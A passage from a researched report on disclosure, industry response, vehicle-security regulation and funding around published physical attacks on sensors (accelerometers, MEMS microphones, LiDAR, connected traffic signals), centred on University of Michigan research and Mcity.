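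Neither of the Sato teams' papers reports a malicious laser attack on a public road. The teams did not examine crashes or police records, so their findings don't rule one out. A jammed LiDAR would leave an unusual pattern in a car's stored data, but an investigator might mistake a convincing false car for an ordinary detection error.

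## How the findings were disclosed

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the affected makers or authorities before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. With a software bug, the finder reports it privately, the two sides agree on a publication date, and the maker releases a patch by then. If a flaw affects many companies, a public body such as a national computer emergency response team can pass the report to all of them.

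The procedure depends on somebody being able to write and deliver a patch. An accelerometer resonates because of the stiffness of its springs and the weight of its mass, which a software update cannot change. The security company Sophos pointed out in 2017 that nobody could recall or replace all of the billions of accelerometers in use. Responsibility is also divided, because one company makes the sensor, another builds it into a product, and a third may write the software that relies on its readings. Each can reasonably say that one of the others should fix the problem.

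### The accelerometer alert of 2017

Trippel and colleagues worked with ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems, to notify the makers of the chips they had tested. ICS-CERT published an alert on 14 March 2017, the month before the team presented its paper in Paris. The original version did not name who had reported the flaws, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2017). The updated version, *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA now hosts, credits the five researchers.

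The alert warned that sound could disable a sensor or, in the worst case, give an attacker some control over a device that relied mainly on the sensor's unchecked readings. It listed 20 sensor models that "may be affected" and described the makers' responses.

| Maker | Models listed | Confirmed the flaws | Response given in the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog Devices | 6 | Yes | Security advisory |
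| STMicroelectronics | 5 | Yes | None |
| Murata | 5 | Not stated | None |
| InvenSense | 3 | Yes | Statement |
| Bosch | 1 | Yes | Security advisory and mounting instructions |

The numbers for each maker match the 20 models the Michigan team tested, so the list appears to include the three Murata models that showed no resonance. Murata's other two barely crossed the threshold for an effect, which may be why the alert includes no confirmation from the company. Bosch's advisory is numbered BOSCH-2016-0501, which suggests the company opened its case in 2016.

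InvenSense said that successive generations of its sensors had become less sensitive to vibration. For critical uses, it advised the designers of finished products to choose less sensitive sensors and deal with interference in their own designs.

Analog Devices made a similar argument in more detail. It called the effect of loud sound on accelerometers well known and attributed most of it to the circuit board on which the chip sits. Sound bends the board, and the chip measures the board's movement. At the board's own resonant frequency, the resulting acceleration is

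a = Q·d·ω²·sin(ωt)

where d is how far the board would bend without resonance, Q is how much resonance amplifies the bending, and ω is 2π times the tone's frequency. The bending increases with roughly the fourth power of the distance between the board's mounting points, so halving that distance cuts it to about a sixteenth. Analog Devices therefore recommended closer mounting points, stiffer boards, damping material and more distance between speakers and sensors. It suggested that the Michigan team's test board might have been a poor size and badly mounted.

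The team's own results support part of this. The same accelerometer gave much smaller false readings in one phone than in another, so the phone's construction matters. But the resonant frequency hardly changed between the bare chip and the two phones, which would be surprising if the board's resonance caused the effect. Analog Devices said it had built filtering into its products, yet all six of its models gave fluctuating readings in the Michigan tests. Better mounting would weaken an attack but would not remove the flaws in the chip.

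Trippel told Dark Reading that the chips were good hardware, but he wanted their makers to warn customers, who tend to trust sensor data automatically (*Sound Waves Used to Hack Common Data Sensors*, 2017). The team also offered to help the makers remove the problem from their designs, according to eeNews Europe's *Easily tricked MEMS are security threat says university*.

ICS-CERT said it was working with the makers to identify affected products and find out how each company planned to respond. The updated alert includes neither a product list nor the companies' plans, and its one marked change is a reference to the Analog Devices advisory. It is unclear whether ICS-CERT completed the list later. In the paper, the researchers thank Analog Devices, Bosch, InvenSense and Fitbit's security team for their responsiveness, but do not say whether Fitbit changed its step counter.

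### Eight companies and a laser

Sugawara and colleagues disclosed their laser attack on microphones to Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, which ran the voice assistants, and to Analog Devices, a major supplier of MEMS microphones. They also told Ford, Tesla and the lock company August, whose products an attacker could reach through an assistant. They stayed in contact with the companies' security teams, ICS-CERT and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices and laser products. They published the findings on 4 November 2019, a date agreed in advance.

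Amazon said it was reviewing the research and talking to the team, and Google said it was reviewing the paper closely, according to Fox News' *Amazon Alexa, Apple’s Siri and Google Assistant can be hacked using lasers* (2019). Neither statement confirmed the flaw or promised a fix. Apple, Tesla and Ford had not replied to Fox News when it published the article the day after the announcement, which is little evidence of what they were doing privately. Tom's Guide's *Alexa and Google Assistant Speakers Open to Laser Hack Attacks* reported that the researchers were working with Amazon, Facebook, Google and Tesla on ways to stop the attack.

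Nobody could have drawn up a complete list of companies to notify. The researchers warn on their website that any system using MEMS microphones might be vulnerable if it acts on microphone input without asking the user to confirm. "It's difficult to know how many products are affected, because this is so basic," Fu told the New York Times, as quoted in Security Today's *Amazon Echo* (2019).

Some of the easiest fixes were up to companies whose hardware was not at fault. An assistant or lock company could limit wrong PIN guesses in software, which would have stopped the team from unlocking a door by trying thousands of codes. Keeping light out of the microphone required new hardware, and in 2019 the team could not explain exactly how light produced the signal. The team states on its website that the effect is generally independent of colour, but Cyr and colleagues' 2025 measurements contradicted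 this. A manufacturer that relied on that statement might have chosen a filter that blocked the wrong light.

Shi and colleagues' later tests left it uncertain whether makers had strengthened their devices in the meantime.

### Baidu and the driving companies

It is unclear whether the Michigan researchers reported their 2019 and 2020 LiDAR attacks to Baidu or to Velodyne, the maker of the sensor, before publishing, or whether either company replied. Baidu researchers knew about related work, since some of them co-wrote the 2019 study of printed objects that Apollo's LiDAR software missed, and Jin Fang of Baidu Research co-wrote the 2021 study of objects that fooled cameras and LiDAR together. These collaborations don't establish whether Baidu received a security report or what it changed in Apollo.

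The 2021 study has the most detailed public count of companies contacted. Cao and colleagues informed 31 companies that were developing or testing autonomous vehicles, and 17 had replied by 25 April 2021. The project's website lists 19 replies by 18 May, shortly before the paper appeared. A later poster lists 18 by 14 January 2022. The team does not explain the drop, which may be a mistake.

Most of the companies that replied were investigating whether the attack affected them and how badly, and some had met the researchers. The team did not name the companies or publish the results of their investigations. It could not check whether the companies were affected because it had no access to their software. The companies that did not reply may also have investigated privately.

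The researchers could offer little help in fixing the problem. The best defence they tested still let 66% of attacks succeed, which they did not consider low enough to make the attack impractical. A form of adversarial training, which repeatedly generates attacks while the network learns, left the success rate at 95% even after 900 passes through the training data. In the short term they recommended adding more sensors, which would require a hardware change for a company that already has cars on the road.

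Some of this research also reached the car industry through technical meetings. Slides from a meeting of AUTOSAR, a standards body for car software, describe sensor attacks as a "general & fundamental attack surface" for automated driving (AUTOSAR, 2023).

### A traffic system with a clear owner

The I-SIG traffic signals fit the assumptions of coordinated disclosure more closely because the US Department of Transportation had sponsored the design, the code was public, and engineers could update the roadside computers. The Michigan team published in February 2018, while two cities were deploying the system. The project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, presents the findings as a guideline for securing the design before wider use. It does not mention a report to the department or a response from it, though the two may have been in contact privately.

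The researchers attributed the weaknesses to design choices in the planning algorithm, not coding errors, so no simple patch was available. Experts selected by the department had chosen the algorithm partly because it made good use of data from individual cars. Correcting it meant redesigning the planning for the years when only some cars broadcast, installing faster computers, or adding sensors that could check the messages. Any of these would take engineering work and money from both the cities and the department.

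### Whether to publish

Hardware takes a long time to replace, so the argument for publishing a physical flaw is that chip designers can avoid it in the next generation, even if nobody can repair the current one. Publication also reaches product designers whom the chip maker may never contact. Fu said in IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* that he hoped to get the industry to discuss why it trusted its sensors. He suggested moving the resonant frequency into the ultrasonic range, where ordinary speakers perform poorly.

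The argument against publishing the details is that they remain useful to attackers for as long as the devices stay in use. A software bug is much less useful to attackers once users install the patch, but a microphone sold in 2019 will respond to a laser until its owner replaces it. The Light Commands website lists the equipment with prices, which total less than $600. The website for the 2021 fusion study links to code and data, which let other researchers check the results but also save an attacker some work.

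Analog Devices says that its data sheets list each accelerometer's resonant frequency, so the Michigan paper gave attackers little new information by measuring it. The paper's new contribution was a way to use resonance to make a sensor output a reading the attacker chose. Legal limits on laser power offered less protection than they might seem to. Sugawara and colleagues bought laser pointers online, most of them labeled 5 milliwatts, and some produced as much as 1 watt, 200 times the labeled power.

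Critics in 2017 questioned the importance of the accelerometer attack more than the decision to publish it. Mike Murray of the mobile security company Lookout told Dark Reading that it presented "no real-world risk", because accelerometer data was rarely used for anything dangerous. That is too broad, since accelerometers trigger airbags, although the Michigan team had not attacked an airbag system. Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher at Pennsylvania State University, also rated the specific attack a low risk. But he told IEEE Spectrum that devices relying blindly on their sensors was a big, wider problem, and that designers should limit the security decisions they base on data they cannot validate.

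Parts of the Michigan team's work were patent pending, and the team was trying to sell protective software to manufacturers through the university. The team therefore had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, though its paper openly described the software defences and the attack they could not stop.

The public record doesn't settle the dispute. The Light Commands team reported no sign of malicious use, but an injected command can look like an ordinary one in a device's records, so misuse might go unnoticed. There is also little evidence that publication led to better hardware. InvenSense described its sensors as already improving, and LiDAR makers introduced random timing to prevent interference between neighbouring sensors. In 2023, Jeong and colleagues still found resonance in gyroscope models that researchers had identified as vulnerable years earlier. The best-documented result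 is that some chip makers publicly acknowledged the problem and told designers how to reduce it.

### What vehicle rules ask about sensors

Vehicle rules address divided responsibility by placing duties on the carmaker. To get a new type of vehicle approved under UN Regulation 155, which came into force in 2021, a carmaker must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity risks, including those from its suppliers. It must also watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities after the cars are sold. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

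An annex to the regulation lists threats that carmakers have to consider. One is the manipulation of information collected by a sensor, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The matching countermeasure, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, suits an attack with a magnet better than one with a laser at the roadside. The annex also covers false messages from other vehicles and calls for checks on their authenticity and integrity, but the I-SIG study showed that a message can pass such checks and still report a false position.

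ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard published in 2021, describes how to assess these risks. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, estimate how serious the harm would be and rate how feasible the attack is. They then decide whether to reduce the risk, share it, accept it or avoid it. The standard does not prescribe a particular defence, such as random pulse timing for LiDAR.

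One method in the standard rates the feasibility of an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. An attack with a laser that has to track a moving car would probably be rated difficult, so a carmaker could follow the standard and still accept the risk. The rating should change as equipment becomes cheaper and aiming improves, so published experiments can affect the assessment even when they don't lead to a patch.

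US guidance is more specific about sensors but has no legal force. In its 2022 *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, the road safety agency NHTSA advises manufacturers to consider LiDAR and radar spoofing and jamming, GPS spoofing, camera blinding, altered road signs and inputs that cause false detections in machine-learning systems. It also encourages them to give outside researchers a way to report vulnerabilities. The guidance doesn't set a test that sensors must pass or a distance at which a car must resist a laser.

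## Mcity, ties to carmakers and the researchers' later posts

In July 2015 the University of Michigan opened Mcity, a 32-acre imitation town in Ann Arbor where connected and automated vehicles can be tested away from other traffic. The partnership of companies and public bodies behind the site is also called Mcity, and it uses its members' fees to fund research at the university. Four of the attack studies list Mcity among their funders, so carmakers and suppliers probably helped pay for research into the weaknesses of technology they were developing.

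### The site and its members

Durbin (2015), in *University of Michigan opens test "city" for autonomous cars*, reported that Mcity cost $10 million and had a roundabout, building facades, and brick and gravel roads. A few weeks earlier, Gardner Business Media's *U-Mich Mobility Test Facility to Open in July* reported a cost of $6.5 million, three lane-miles of road and 13 intersections. The two cost figures may cover different parts of the project.

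The university's Mobility Transformation Center designed Mcity with the state transport department. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M opens Mcity test environment*, the site was meant for "rigorous, repeatable testing" of new technology before it reached public streets. Repeatable tests are useful in security research because a team can run the same scene with and without an attack and compare the results.

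The centre started with 13 founding companies that each pledged $1 million over three years, according to Gardner Business Media's *U-Mich Names Founding Partners for Driverless Car Test*. Five were carmakers (Ford, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Toyota), three were parts suppliers (Bosch, Delphi and Denso) and two sold traffic-signal equipment (Econolite and Iteris). The others were State Farm, Verizon and Xerox. Gardner Business Media's *U-Mich Mobility Center Adds 27 Affiliate Sponsors* reported that 27 suppliers had joined at a lower level, for $150,000 each over three years. The two groups' pledges totalled about $17 million.

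Henry Liu, a co-author of the 2018 traffic-signal study, has directed Mcity since 2022. He wrote in his director's letter that membership fees had paid for more than $25 million of research at Michigan in ten years. Mcity had funded 60 projects, including some in law and business, an average of about $400,000 each if the two figures cover the same projects.

By Liu's figures, Mcity's membership fell from 68 companies in 2015–2018 to 52 in the next three years and 26 in the three years after that. In December 2024 it had 15. Federal money has become more important. Mcity attracted over $50 million in federal research funding in three years, twice what members' fees had provided in ten years.

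In March 2025, the university merged Mcity into its Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), which studies road safety, and made Liu director of both. UMTRI's leaders had helped plan and launch the test site, as DBusiness reported in *University of Michigan’s Transportation Research Institute and Mcity Join Forces*. In 2026, Mcity was advertising a new membership model for established companies and startups. Members can use the test track, a data engine, and mixed-reality testing, which combines a real vehicle on the track with simulated traffic.

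### Mcity's own cybersecurity work

Mcity lists 11 cybersecurity projects with budget years from 2015 to 2022. Some meet ordinary industry needs, such as guidance on securing Ethernet networks inside cars. Five have a Michigan attack researcher as a lead and deal with sensors, perception software or traffic infrastructure.

André Weimerskirch, a researcher at UMTRI, led much of the early work. In 2014 he began a project, described in Mcity's *Cybersecurity Test Lab*, to set up a lab to evaluate cars, their components and automotive security products. In 2015 he led Mcity's *Cybersecurity Road Map for AVs*, which aimed to define the security automated vehicles would need at each level of automation from 0 (none) to 4 (the car drives itself under set conditions).

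The road-map project led to a white paper that Mcity released in January 2018. By then Weimerskirch was also vice president of cybersecurity at Lear, a car parts supplier. The white paper introduced the Mcity Threat Identification Model, a method for rating how likely and how harmful an attack would be. Analysts consider the attacker's skill and motive, the vulnerable part of the vehicle, how the attacker could get in, and the consequences for privacy, safety and finances. *Risk Assessment for Cooperative Automated Driving* (Dominic, Chhawri and colleagues, 2016) had already described the model in detail. Weimerskirch was one of its five authors.

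Mcity's *Cybersecurity in self-driving cars* (2018) summarises a trial of the method on automated parking, scored on a ten-point scale. Two attacks tied as the most likely, at 6. In one, a mechanic disables the car's range sensors to create extra repair work. In the other, an expert hacker sends a false signal to the car's receiver to turn off remote parking. A thief spoofing the remote-parking signal to steal the car scored highest for impact, at 7.

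These scores are expert judgements made without testing the attacks, and they cover only attacks the analysts had thought of. The method was published three years before anyone reported that a laser could issue voice commands, so an analyst using it in 2016 would have had no reason to rate that attack. But the method does make analysts consider motive, which researchers rarely do in laboratory studies of sensors. The mechanic has a reason to attack, already has the car in the workshop and needs no special equipment.

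### Who paid for the attack studies

The best evidence of who paid for a study is its acknowledgements. The table shows the sponsors that five of the studies name.

| Study | US government | Mcity | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| False messages to traffic signals (2018) | National Science Foundation (NSF), Office of Naval Research | Yes | None |
| Fake LiDAR obstacle in Apollo (2019) | NSF, Office of Naval Research | Yes | None |
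| LiDAR attack without knowledge of the model (2020) | NSF | Yes | None |
| Laser commands to microphones (2020) | NSF, DARPA, Air Force Research Laboratory | Yes | Japan Society for the Promotion of Science; gifts from Intel, AMD and Analog Devices |
| Printed objects that fool cameras and LiDAR (2021) | NSF, Army Research Office, Department of Transportation | No | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures Foundation |

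The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, supported all five studies. The studies do not list how much each sponsor gave, so the size of Mcity's share is unclear.

The papers also don't name the Mcity projects that supported them, but some matches are likely. Liu and Mao led Mcity's 2017 project *Cybersecurity of Transportation Infrastructure in a Connected-Vehicle Environment*, and Yiheng Feng was on the team. All three co-wrote the traffic-signal study. Kevin Fu and Sara Rampazzi, who both worked on the laser-command research, were part of Mcity's 2018 project *Protecting Automotive Analog Sensor Security*. It aimed to design vehicles that remain trustworthy even when their sensors are cheap and insecure.

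Mcity's 2019 project *Security Analysis of Machine-Learning-Based Sensing in CAV Systems* (connected and automated vehicles), led by Qi Alfred Chen and Mao, is the closest match to the spoofing research. The researchers planned to measure what a sensor attack could do, express those limits as mathematical functions, and use those functions to search for weaknesses in the machine-learning model. The 2019 LiDAR study followed the same steps.

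Research funded by Mcity did not always use its test track. The 2017 project planned penetration tests there, and the 2019 project planned experiments on real systems, such as the Apollo system at the site. The published LiDAR and traffic-signal studies instead relied on indoor experiments, recordings and simulation, and the laser team worked in corridors and from a bell tower. The clearest use of the site came later, when Zhang and colleagues recorded three LiDAR-equipped cars there for their 2023 study of shared perception, but they ran their attacks on the recordings.

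Having a Michigan author doesn't show that a paper had Mcity funding. Four of the researchers on the 2021 study of printed objects had studied or worked at Michigan, yet the study doesn't credit Mcity. *WALNUT*, the 2017 accelerometer study, appeared before the only sensor project that Mcity lists under Fu's name. Mcity's cybersecurity list includes no project led by Atul Prakash, who co-wrote the stop-sign study. *Poltergeist*, by Ji and colleagues, has an even weaker connection, since Fu was its only Michigan author.

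### Access, expertise and possible pressure

Mcity gave researchers contact with people who knew the industry. The traffic-signal study thanks Weimerskirch for his feedback, and Mcity lists him as its cybersecurity lead alongside his job at Lear. Mcity says its members may in turn join working groups and sit on the technology advisory board of CCAT, a federally supported transport research centre also part of UMTRI.

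This closeness could discourage researchers from embarrassing a member, but there is some evidence against that. Mcity helped to fund the laser study, which reported that the voice service of Ford, a founding member, set no limit on wrong PIN guesses. Analog Devices gave the same team a gift, although it supplied the kind of microphone they attacked and Fu's earlier study had found flaws in all six of its accelerometer models. The traffic-signal study criticised a design sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, the main funder of Ann Arbor's large trial of connected vehicles.

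Sponsorship did not stop publication of these studies, but that doesn't show whether it affected which projects Mcity funded or which products researchers chose to test. The two LiDAR studies with Mcity money used Baidu Apollo, whose maker was not a founding member, but a simpler explanation for that choice is that Apollo's code was public and the carmakers' code was not. The reluctance to name affected companies can't be attributed to Mcity either, because the clearest example, the 2021 study of printed objects, had no Mcity funding.

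There is better evidence of a commercial incentive to oversell a defence. In July 2017, University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships' *Using Sound to Hack Critical Vehicle Sensors* promoted the software that Fu's team had developed against sound attacks. It said the software could "effectively detect and prevent malicious acoustic interference" and was of particular interest to the car industry. The team's own paper acknowledged that its software methods could not stop one of its two attacks. The University of Michigan still lists a related invention for accelerometers, with Fu, Ofir Weisse, Peter Honeyman and Timothy Trippel as inventors.

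### Where the researchers went

Most of the senior researchers behind the sensor attacks have left Michigan. Where a record shows someone in a later post, the table gives the year of that record.

| Person | Role at Michigan | Best-known study there | Later post | Latest documented work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi Alfred Chen | Doctoral student | Traffic signals, 2018 | University of California, Irvine (2023) | Security of automated driving |
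| Kevin Fu | Associate professor | *WALNUT*, 2017 | Northeastern University (2025) | Sensor and medical-device security |
| Sara Rampazzi | Research investigator | *Light Commands*, 2020 | University of Florida (2022) | Hiding obstacles from LiDAR |
| Daniel Genkin | Faculty member | *Light Commands*, 2020 | Georgia Institute of Technology | Attacks on processors |
| Chaowei Xiao | Doctoral student | Stop-sign stickers, 2017 | NVIDIA and Arizona State University (2021) | Objects that fool cameras and LiDAR |
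| Yulong Cao | Doctoral student | Fake LiDAR obstacle, 2019 | Not confirmed; at Michigan in 2022 | Hiding obstacles from LiDAR |
| Benjamin Cyr | Doctoral student | *Light Commands*, 2020 | Not confirmed | How lasers affect microphones |
| Jiachen Sun | Doctoral student | LiDAR attack and defences, 2020 | Not confirmed; on an Mcity project in 2022 | Defences for vehicle perception |
| Timothy Trippel | Doctoral student | *WALNUT*, 2017 | Not confirmed | Defence for accelerometers |

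Doctoral students normally leave when they finish, so a Michigan entry for 2022 says little about where someone works now.

Chen was the first of the researchers to move. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, 2023) dates his post at Irvine from 2018 and names his group AS2Guard, short for Autonomous & Smart Systems Guard. It lists the 2018 traffic-signal study and the 2019 LiDAR study among the group's research, although Chen did the traffic-signal study at Michigan and Michigan led the LiDAR study.

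Michigan lost a hardware laboratory when Fu moved to Northeastern. He chaired the committee for *Protecting the Security of Sensor Systems* (Bolton, 2022), a Michigan doctoral thesis, and Mao and Rampazzi were also members. By March 2024, the slides for *Protecting Health Care and Cyberphysical Systems* (Fu and Long, 2024) listed him as a professor at Northeastern and director of the Archimedes Center, the medical-device security centre he had run at Michigan. The slides credit a National Science Foundation grant that had also helped fund *Light Commands*, so some of that research's funding continued after he left.

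These moves can make it unclear who did the research. A Northeastern University article credits the *Poltergeist* attack to Fu and his team, but Zhejiang University led the work, and Fu was at Michigan when the paper appeared.

### What travelled, and who leads now

The LiDAR work moved to Irvine, where researchers continued to measure what a laser can do before searching for an attack within those limits. Sato and colleagues, at Irvine and Keio University, did this for newer sensors, then tested attacks on real vehicles, as the Mcity project had planned to do. Irvine researchers also studied attacks on other targets. Shen (2022), a doctoral thesis that Chen supervised, covers attacks on traffic-light detection and on the software that combines sensor data to locate a vehicle.

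Rampazzi's move made the University of Florida a partner in the research on the LiDAR removal attack, which Cao and Mao still worked on at Michigan. At Northeastern, Fu teaches transduction attacks. *Sound and Sensors* (Fu, 2025), a September lecture, covers them alongside side channels, which are unintended physical routes into or out of a computer. Zhejiang, where Wenyuan Xu works, has become the strongest centre for combining sensor physics with attacks on machine vision. Its researchers led both *Poltergeist* and its successor, *TPatch*.

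Shared grants kept some of the old partnerships going. In *Exposing and Mitigating Security/Safety Concerns of CAVs*, Mao, Chen and Feng describe a joint project between Michigan, Irvine and Purdue to build a platform on which companies and regulators could test products against the latest attacks. The acknowledgements of the 2020 LiDAR study list both of the project's grant numbers, and those of the 2021 study of printed objects list one. The researchers' moves turned one university's research into a network of several, with much of its money from the same federal agency.

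### Vehicle security at Michigan in 2025 and 2026

Mao is still at Michigan, and the work there now focuses more on software and communication between vehicles. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) reports on the first year of a project that the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (CCAT) ran for the US Department of Transportation. Zhi-Li Zhang is at the University of Minnesota, according to CCAT's *Yiheng Feng, Z. Morley Mao, & Zhi-Li Zhang CCAT Research Review*.

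Part of the project deals with vehicles that share what their sensors detect. If one car's data arrives late, the objects in it have moved and the combined picture is wrong. Zhang and colleagues reported that their method improved accuracy by 1.1% to 11.6% under such delays. They also built a detector that uses roadside equipment to look for attacks. For attacks that interfere with timing, it was 100% accurate on recorded data and 96% accurate in live operation, with an average lead time of 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 19 metres. For attacks on the messages themselves, it was 92.86% accurate in live operation. The team chose the attacks used in these tests, so the results don't establish how the detector would perform against someone trying to avoid it.

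Mao also leads an Mcity project with Weimerskirch that began in 2022, and Mcity's site still marks it as in progress. Mcity's *Towards Attack-resilient and Robust Perception Systems for CAVs* describes an attempt to escape the "arms race" between attacks and defences. The researchers want to rule out what an attacker can physically do to LiDAR, cameras and shared data, rather than train a network to recognise each new attack. Michigan's CARLO defence was an early example of this approach, and its failure against distant fake objects shows how much it depends on describing the physics correctly. The researchers plan to build the defences into Apollo, try them in a simulator and then possibly test them at Mcity. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation lists another project by Mao and Feng, on the safety and security of machine-learning software in automated vehicles and support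 for operating the vehicles remotely.

Research on sensor attacks has continued at the university. Michigan researchers worked with Northeastern and Boeing in 2024 on creating sound with a laser, and Mao co-authored *Banshee*, the 2026 attack on drone cameras.
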